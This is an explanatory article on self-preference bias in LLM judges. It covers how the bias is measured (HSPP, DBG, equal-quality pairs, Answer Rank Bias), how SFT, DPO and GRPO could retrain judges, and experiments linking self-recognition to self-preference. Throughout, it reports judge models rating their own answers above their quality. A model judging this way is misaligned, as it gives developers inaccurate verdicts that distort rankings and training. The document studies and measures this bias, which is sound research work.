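# Training LLM judges not to prefer their own answers

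## Language models as judges and their preference for their own answers

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades other models' answers, either by scoring each answer or by choosing the better of two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and compared it systematically with human rating. They studied it because most questions people ask a chatbot have no reference answer that a program could check the reply against, and human raters are slow and expensive. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Developers now use judges to rank models, select training data and choose between versions of a model in development.

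A judge is itself a model that writes answers. When it grades one of its own, it often rates that answer higher than it deserves.

### One comparison, step by step

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4, as judge, chose its own answer over one that the human rater preferred. A user had asked a chatbot to list the blue items. GPT-4's answer opened with a note that it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten things that are often blue and ended with a request for more context. The answer the human preferred came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, and was just a list of ten blue things.

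To get that verdict, the researchers put the user's request and both lists into one prompt, labeled the lists A and B, and asked the judge for an explanation followed by a letter. The prompt didn't reveal who had written which list. This method is called pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues also describe single-answer grading, where the judge marks one list on its own, and reference-guided grading, where the prompt includes a model solution.

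The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of nearly identical answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so in about 24%. If GPT-4 picks its own answer in a single comparison, it might have done so only because that answer came first. Researchers therefore usually run each comparison twice, once in each order, and either average the two results or call a tie if they conflict.

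GPT-4 is a generative judge here, meaning that it writes its verdict as text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, contrast this kind with the discriminative judge, which writes nothing. It reads the request together with one list and returns a number, and the list with the higher number wins. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs that humans have already compared. The loss for each pair, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

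$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the answer that the human preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r$ the judge's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the judge gave GPT-4's list 2.0 and the plain list 1.2, the difference would be −0.8 and the loss about 1.17, and training would push the plain list's score up relative to the other. Such a judge is a reward model when its scores serve as the reward in training another model. Generative judges can supply rewards too.

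A discriminative judge has no answers of its own, so its nearest equivalent to self-preference is a preference for answers from the language model its developers built it from, or from related models.

### Self-preference, harmful and legitimate, and family preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self" only to mean that the same underlying model wrote and graded the text, under different prompts. They don't claim that the model has any notion of itself, and they point out that a model could favour its own texts without recognising them. Wataoka and colleagues suspect that the cause is familiarity rather than recognition, with judges favouring text they would have been likely to produce themselves, whoever wrote it. *MM-JudgeBias*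 (2026) reports self-preference in models that grade answers about images as well.

A judge's vote for its own answer is not by itself evidence of bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model paired with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answer every time. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code, to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge chooses its own answer and that answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it chooses its own answer although the other is better.

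Their results for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, show how both can be high at once. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, they looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the judge picked its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But in the pairs where its own answer was the wrong one, it still picked it 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model seldom got a problem wrong that its rival got right. (How researchers measure self-preference when nobody can check the answers is a harder matter.)

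The blue lists are one of those harder cases. If the human vote counts as the truth, GPT-4's choice was harmful self-preference. But Wataoka and colleagues consider both lists good, and the disagreement is mostly about style. The distinction still matters for anyone who wants to correct a judge, because a judge that always voted against itself would show no harmful self-preference but would choose wrongly whenever its own answer was better.

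Family preference is the wider tendency to overrate answers from models of the same developer or lineage. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) estimated it separately from self-preference for nine judges, using human ratings to measure quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed both, but Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, rated its own answers too low. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and never let a judge grade its own text. Each family's answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges. So replacing GPT-4 with a sibling model in the blue-list comparison would rule out self-preference in the narrow sense but could leave much of the problem in place.

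### Why it matters for rankings and for training

A few points can be enough to change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues compared their average effect, 6.7 points, with the gaps between neighbouring places in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares chat models. The effect was larger than eight of the nine gaps, which had a median of 1.09 points. They compared only sizes and did not re-rank the leaderboard. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports some direct evidence from another benchmark, whose default judge, GPT-4-Turbo, placed GPT models slightly higher than human voters did, and Claude models lower.

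Self-preference is arguably more worrying when a judge's verdicts are used for training than when they are used for evaluation, because the bias can pass into the new model. Suppose a developer has GPT-4 label thousands of answer pairs and trains a new model to produce the preferred kind. Whenever GPT-4 favours an answer for opening with a disclaimer, the new model learns to open with one too. Wataoka and colleagues warn that a judge's own style and policies can spread this way. Panickssery and colleagues list several methods in which the same model can write and grade answers: reward modelling, self-refinement, and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares answers using written principles. When the judge and the model being trained are the same or closely related, the judge's errors tend to favour habits that the trained model already has, and collecting more verdicts from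 the same judge does not cancel those errors out.

### Where a correction can enter

There are five places at which someone can intervene.

1. The judge's training data. Developers can remove or relabel examples that carry the preference, or add pairs in which the judge's own answer rightly loses.
2. The training objective, that is, what the training rewards or penalises.
3. The judge's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it reads. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to these numbers while the judge works.
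4. The prompt and the answers in it. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes giving the judge a correct reference answer, and Chen and colleagues found that long written reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.
5. The combination of several verdicts, as in a panel, where several judges vote or their scores are averaged.

Work on the first two is training-time debiasing, which changes the judge's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The last two are post-hoc correction, which does not change the weights. Steering does not change them either, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not normally have.

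A judge retrained not to prefer its own answers needs no extra calls or special prompt. But retraining changes the weights that produce all of the judge's verdicts, including those on answers it did not write, so fixing this bias can damage judgments that were fine before.

### Three ways to train a judge

The experiments on training-time debiasing rely mostly on three general methods. For a generative judge, the input $x$ is the whole judging prompt, including the user's request and both blue lists, and the output $y$ is the verdict, made up of the explanation and the final letter. Here A is GPT-4's list, B is the plain one, and we treat the human vote for B as correct.

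Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on example inputs with the desired outputs. The developer writes or collects a good verdict for each prompt, here one that ends in B, and training makes that text more likely, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhou and colleagues give the loss for a judge as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

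where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the number of tokens in the verdict, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability of the next token given the prompt and the verdict so far. SFT is simple, and it copies whatever the examples contain. If another model wrote them, its mistakes and tastes come along.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, learns from pairs of outputs. For the blue lists the preferred output $y_w$ is a verdict for B and the dispreferred output $y_l$ is a verdict for A. The loss depends on how far training has moved each verdict $y$ from where it started, a quantity that can be written as

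$$m(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For one training pair, the DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to the reference.

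At the start the two models are identical, so $m$ is zero for both verdicts and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the verdict for B and halves that of the verdict for A, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly change the weights more than those it already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could severely degrade the model's output.

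The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. The older procedure trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning to maximise its reward, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem, in which the best model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

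$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the reward-model loss given earlier for discriminative judges, and $Z(x)$ cancels, because it is the same for both outputs. What remains is the DPO loss, with no separate reward model to train.

In standard DPO the pairs are fixed before training begins. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, instead has the model produce fresh outputs as it learns. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ outputs, and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Zhou and colleagues, in applying the method to a judge, give 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for one that does not, and subtract 0.5 for a broken format. The method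 then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one round of samples can change the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by omitting this network.

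Suppose the judge writes four verdicts on the blue lists and only one picks B, the correct answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct verdict gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four pick A, every reward equals the mean and the comparison provides no training signal. This is a problem for the judges that most need correcting, because a judge that reaches the right verdict one time in ten will produce four wrong ones in about 66% of groups of four. Larger groups make this less likely, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

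With GRPO, the reward depends on the final letter and the format, so the judge can use any reasoning that leads to correct verdicts, whereas SFT trains it to imitate someone else's reasoning word for word. But all three methods need someone to decide that B is the right answer. A human decided this for the blue lists. When developers use another LLM's verdicts instead, the judge can also learn that LLM's preferences. A fine-tuned judge has teacher preference bias if it overrates answers written by the LLM that supplied its training verdicts.

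## How self-preference is measured and what can be mistaken for it

A developer who retrains a judge has to show that it prefers its own answers less than before. The obvious measure is the self-win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. This rate alone cannot separate bias from quality, because a strong judge may be right to prefer its own answers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem into a formula. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who separated harmful from legitimate self-preference.) They treat the judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias term, and set the bias to zero for other models' answers. If $\delta$ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the rival's, and $b$ is the judge's bias toward itself, then

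$$P(\text{judge picks its own answer}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, as before. An unbiased judge whose answers are one unit better than its rival's has $\delta = 1$ and $b = 0$, and picks itself 73% of the time. A biased judge whose answers are no better than its rival's has $\delta = 0$ and $b = 1$, and also picks itself 73% of the time. Researchers have tried at least four ways of getting rid of $\delta$.

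### Counting wrong choices

The harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP) relies on an answer key. It covers only the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right, so every vote for the judge's own answer is an error:

$$\text{HSPP} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs in which its own answer is wrong and the rival's is right}}$$

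Chen and colleagues, who introduced it, compute this separately against each of seven rival models and average the seven results.

Suppose a judge and a rival have both answered 1,000 mathematics problems, and in 200 of them the judge was wrong and the rival right. If the judge picks its own answer in 120 of those 200 pairs, its HSPP is 60%. A judge choosing at random would pick its own answer about 100 times, for an HSPP of 50%, and between 86 and 114 times in 19 out of 20 such experiments. So 120 is probably more than luck, but only the ten points above 50% are evidence of bias.

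The chance level also depends on how researchers combine the two presentation orders. Chen and colleagues record a tie if the two firm verdicts conflict. Under that rule, a judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would pick its own answer in both orders a quarter of the time, for an HSPP of 25%. The 86% they found for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics problems is therefore far above chance. The same model's raw self-win rate on those problems was just 55%.

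HSPP requires an answer key, so it works for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions but not for most requests to a chatbot. The other three measures are attempts to measure self-preference without an answer key.

### Comparing the judge with gold judges

*Beyond the Surface* replaces the answer key with three other LLMs: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their averaged verdict is the gold judgment, and the DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

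$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

with the average taken over requests $x$. In practice this is the win rate that the judge gives its own answers, minus the win rate that the gold judges give the same answers.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, and each then judged the pairs of answers. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, and the gold judges gave it 54.5%. The DBG score subtracts the second figure from the first, so by that score Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's judgement only with Llama's, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

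The gold judges are also LLMs with their own preferences. On 100 requests, they agreed with human annotators in 74% of cases, although the overall win rates for the stronger model were close (66% from the gold judges, 63% from the humans). Under the formula, a bias of $b = 0.5$ adds about 12 points to the win rate when the two answers are equally good, but less than 2 points when $\delta = 3$. A small DBG score is therefore weak evidence of low bias for a model that is much better or much worse than its rival.

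### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to make $\delta$ zero by choosing suitable pairs of answers. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. They treat two answers to the same request as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers had average scores of 9.25 and 9.375.

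The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a choice counts only if it picks the same answer both times. Let $\rho$ be the share of equal-quality pairs in which the judge firmly picks its own answer over another model's. For the baseline, Yang and colleagues take pairs written entirely by other models, designate one answer in each as the target, and let $\rho_{\text{null}}$ be the share in which the judge firmly picks the target. The self-preference bias is

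$$\text{SPB} = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest value. It picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, so on this measure it preferred other models' answers to its own.

The subtraction probably doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition includes every pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so a taste for length raises one count and lowers the other. This leaves half the share of outside pairs that the judge decides consistently. Subtracting it is a sensible correction for inconsistent judging, but a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still get a positive score.

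The matching is also rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines equality. But when three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic equal-or-unequal labels for 79.8% of pairs, even though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard cases. Yang and colleagues also report that their main conclusions hold with stricter and looser margins.

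### The same answer ranked by different judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the authors' names hidden and the order shuffled. To get the Answer Rank Bias (ARB) of a single answer, the researchers average the places that the outside judges gave it, counting 1 as the best, and subtract the place that its own author gave it:

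$$\text{ARB} = \bar{r}_{\text{outside}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

If the seven outside judges put an answer in fifth place on average and its own author puts it second, the bias is +3.

Every judge ranks the same text, so its quality cancels out, but disagreement about what makes an answer good can still affect the measured bias. If a judge is the only one to notice that its own answer was right, Answer Rank Bias counts this as self-preference. How often this happens is unknown, because Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their blinded physician review. Outside judges that promote their own answers also inflate the measure slightly, because they push all the other answers down. If all eight judges promoted their own answers by the same amount, the measured bias would be about one seventh too large.

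### Judges that cannot tell good answers from bad

A coin-flipping judge has no preference for anything, but its score depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | What the judge's choice of its own answer is compared with | Result for a coin-flipping judge |
|---|---|---|
| HSPP | An answer key | 50%, or 25% if it must pick its own answer in both orders |
| DBG score | The gold judges' win rate for the same answers | 50% minus the gold win rate |
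| Equal-quality SPB | Its choices between other models' answers | 0 |
| Answer Rank Bias | Outside judges' ranking of the same answer | The outside judges' average place minus 4.5, with eight answers |

With the DBG score, guessing can look like severe bias. If the gold judges give a weak model a win rate of 8% and the model, as judge, picks at random, its DBG score is 42 points. *Beyond the Surface* reports 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest model in its series, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version, and concludes that larger models are less biased. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reused the answers released with that paper and found that when the smallest model's own answer was the worse one, the model gave it an average probability of 49.8%. It gave other models' inferior answers practically the same probability, which suggests it was guessing.

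With equal-quality pairs, the error is in the opposite direction, and a judge that guesses looks unbiased. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an SPB of −0.1 points, the closest to zero of all twenty models, but it changed its choice almost every time the order of the answers changed. It picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the designated outside answer in both orders in another 0.7%.

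Yang and colleagues first test discriminability, a judge's ability to tell a clearly better answer from a clearly worse one. To pass, a judge must pick the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so in 51. Seven of the twenty models failed, including DeepSeek-R1 with 55 and Kimi K2 Thinking with 51, which is surprising for two strong reasoning models. The prompt required a one-letter reply, which may not have suited them.

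The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb. Gemma-3-12B failed with 78% and Gemma-3-27B passed with 81%, but that gap is well within the sampling error for 100 pairs. Some test like this is still necessary, because training that scrambled a judge's verdicts could bring its SPB to zero.

### Questions that the judge itself got wrong

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues identified a subtler problem with HSPP. HSPP covers only questions that the judge answered wrongly. The judge is least able to recognise a correct answer to those questions, so it may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

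Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let $s_J(x, o_J, o_R)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for its own answer $o_J$ over the rival's correct answer $o_R$, and let $o_K$ be the wrong answer of a stand-in model $K$. The preference that remains is

$$T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\big]$$

In the invented example, the judge picked its own wrong answer in 120 of 200 pairs, an HSPP of 60%. If it also picks the stand-in's wrong answer in 108 of 200, then only 12 of the 120 choices, or 6 percentage points of the HSPP, are due to who wrote the answer.

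The team repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance. On average, they write, the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference, which leaves 10.4% above the control. The figure is a share of the measured effect, so it doesn't mean that 89.6% of judges are unbiased or that 89.6% of votes for one's own answer are legitimate. (The abstract attaches the same number to the cases that stay significant, but the body and the conclusion use it in the sense given here.)

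The individual results also vary widely around the average. Averaging the percentage reductions from 50 of the paper's experiments, leaving out four on news summaries, reproduces the reported figure. In 16 of those 50, the reduction is more than 100%, meaning that the judge voted for other models' wrong answers more readily than for its own, and these cases pull the average up. Some large models kept a substantial preference. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%, and 23.3 points of that remained after the control. For Qwen2.5-72B, 19.3 of 62.0 points remained.

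The four news-summary experiments repeated work by Panickssery and colleagues, whose results had linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. With the control in place, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 labelled which summary was better, so this evidence is weaker than the results with answer keys.

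The stand-in's answer may be wrong in a more obvious way than the judge's. The team checked this by using only stand-ins that had made the same mistake as the judge, and got similar but noisier results. Family preference could also distort the control. If the stand-in belongs to the same model family as the judge, and the judge favours that whole family, the difference between the two votes will be too small.

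Whether the judge erred from bias or from ignorance may not matter much to someone who only wants a correct ranking, but it matters a great deal for retraining, because teaching a judge to distrust its own style will not help it with problems it can't solve. The control has already weakened the case for one proposed remedy, having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that this reduced HSPP, but after accounting for the stand-in answers the benefit is inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase the self-preference of some Qwen models.

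### How large it is in recent judges

Ansari and colleagues made the most recent measurements, using judges that include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. The two middle columns are derived from the win rates and biases that the study reports.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place outside judges gave them | Answer Rank Bias |
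|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest to explain without self-preference. The other judges put its answers near the middle of the list, where guessing would give a bias close to zero, but it put them near the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competitors, but outside judges already put it second on average, so it could not have scored much more than +1. Its score of +0.97 is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat its own answers if they were mediocre. Outside judges put the two Qwen judges' answers near the bottom, where noise in a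 judge's ranking tends to move an answer up. Ansari and colleagues take the Qwen judges' positive values as proof that weak models prefer themselves too, but a slightly erratic judge with no self-preference would produce the same values.

The average barely changed, to +1.26, when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without a list of criteria. In simulated consultations with patients it was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Scores and ranks can also lead to different conclusions. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It presumably marked all answers strictly, so someone who looked only at its scores would have concluded that it was biased against itself.

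Judges also ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so unlike the design of Awuni and colleagues, it can't separate family preference from self-preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference in ten other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The judges scored these selections, not prose written by the models, on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After a statistical correction for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections,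 self-preference averaged 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave almost everything one of two scores reduced the average to 0.003.

The two studies can both be right if judges mainly prefer their own way of writing, since the story selections contain none of the judge's own writing. Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity explains self-preference, because each model's selections had a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier named the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But their result is weak evidence against a preference for familiar wording, which could not have affected these judgments. Although self-preference averaged zero, it varied a good deal between judges, and some may favour themselves while others do the reverse.

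### Whether more capable judges show less of it

Stronger models do not reliably show less self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that they had a higher HSPP on mathematics and factual questions. *Beyond the Surface* found the opposite with the DBG score, but much of that result could come from small models guessing. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies its control to the same AlpacaEval answers, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters show no self-preference, while the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions show self-preference of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points.

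Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its SPB. Among the 13 models that passed their discriminability test, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between. In the medical study, the more capable model showed the larger bias in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen families, but the smaller bias in the Google family. A developer therefore can't assume that replacing a judge with a newer or larger one will remove the bias.

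### Hiding and revealing the authors' names

To test whether judges favour their own answers because they know which ones are theirs, Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer to 200 of their questions with the name of its model. The average bias fell slightly, from +1.24 places with hidden names to +1.15 with visible ones. After correction for multiple tests, only the decline for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant. Most of the preference was therefore present without names, and showing them didn't increase it.

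Chae and colleagues found that labels had a large effect on scores. They told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and sometimes the label was false. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's, compared with the scores they gave without labels.

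The wording may account for the difference. A model has to recognize "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The tasks also differed, since the medical judges ranked eight answers side by side and Chae's judges rated one selection at a time. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores, so it doesn't make judges more generous on every criterion. Hiding authorship is worth doing, particularly where a prompt would otherwise tell the model that the draft is its own, but the medical results suggest that most of the bias will remain.

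### What a claim to have debiased a judge must show

All of this sets a fairly high bar for anyone who claims to have removed self-preference by training. The comparison should use the same answers before and after, and the judge should pass at least these checks:

1. It picks its own answer less often when that answer is worse, and about as often as before when that answer is better. A fall in the overall self-win rate could come from either.
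2. It still recognises the better answer in pairs of clearly unequal quality, including pairs in which neither answer is its own.
3. Its preference also falls relative to other models' wrong answers. If training has merely made the judge better at mathematics, it will vote for fewer wrong answers of any origin, and its HSPP will drop although its self-preference has not changed. That would be a better judge, but it would not be a debiased one.
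4. The result holds in both presentation orders, with the chance level and the number of pairs stated. A strong model may fail so few questions that a handful of verdicts decides the outcome. For Qwen2.5-72B, the controlled mathematics result rested on 20 failures.
5. The result holds with authorship hidden, on kinds of task that were not in the training data, and for answers by sibling models. The researchers also have to say whose answers count as the judge's own, because training the judge may change how it writes.

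## Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text

One explanation of self-preference is that a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them. If this is right, training the judge to stop recognising its own writing should also remove the preference. The main evidence comes from an early experiment in the opposite direction, in which Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own text better and found that the models also came to prefer it more.

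### The summarisation experiment

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Both datasets include a human-written summary of every article, which is one sentence in XSUM and a few short highlights in CNN/DailyMail.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles from one dataset and kept the other 500 for testing. Each training example contained an article and two summaries, one by the model and one by another model or a human. The model was asked which summary it had written and had to answer "1" or "2". Some runs used only 2 or 10 training examples.

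The researchers tested the model by asking it about each pair of summaries twice, once to identify the summary it had written and once to choose the one it preferred. The score is the probability the model gives to its own summary, averaged over both presentation orders, so 0.5 is chance.

They also trained control models on questions that had nothing to do with authorship: which summary was longer, which had more vowels, and which was more readable by a standard formula. Two further controls learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These are the scores for GPT-3.5 when both training and testing used CNN/DailyMail:

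| Training task | Recognition of own summaries | Preference for own summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own text, 2 examples | 0.497 | 0.423 |
| Own text, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Own text, 500 articles | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Readability | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Random answers | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Always "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

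Training on 500 articles raised models' recognition of their own text from about chance to nearly perfect, and their preference for it rose too. The effect carried over between datasets. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 scored 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference on CNN/DailyMail. Panickssery and colleagues found a linear relation between the two scores across all their models, including the controls.

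The results for Llama 2 are much less clear. The researchers write that both models passed 90% recognition after training, but a table in their preprint gives Llama 2 a score of 0.454 on XSUM after training on XSUM. In a separate count, the same model picked out its own summary in both orders in 65% of pairs and the wrong one in 8%, which is hard to reconcile with that score. The linear relation is therefore best supported for GPT-3.5.

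### Runs that lowered recognition

Debiasing requires a model's self-recognition to fall, and in some control runs it did. After training on length, GPT-3.5's self-recognition score fell from 0.481 to 0.169 and its self-preference score from 0.431 to 0.188, which appears to be what a developer would want.

With a recognition score of 0.169, the judge could still tell the summaries apart quite well, but it claimed the wrong one as its own. It also preferred the other author's summary by a similar margin, so the training had turned a mild bias against its own summaries into a strong one. This is probably because the judge had learned to pick the longer summary, and GPT-3.5's were usually shorter.

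The run with random answers brought both scores to about 0.5, but only because that judge reversed its choice in every pair when the order of the summaries changed. None of the runs produced a judge that could still tell good summaries from bad ones but could not tell its own from others'.

The control runs also suggest another explanation for the main result. The recognition and preference prompts had the same system message and layout, and both asked for a "1" or a "2". Fine-tuning may simply have taught the model one rule for choosing between two summaries, which it then applied to both questions. After GPT-3.5 was trained to answer "1", it chose the same position in every test pair for both questions, which shows that habits did carry over. In the length run, the training question did not concern authorship, but preference still changed.

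Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model recognises its own text by its length, then length is how recognition works, not a rival explanation for it. That is a fair reply about cues, but the model could still have learned a rule on one prompt that carries over to a very similar one. They present their results as initial evidence for a causal link and say that the correlation alone doesn't prove one.

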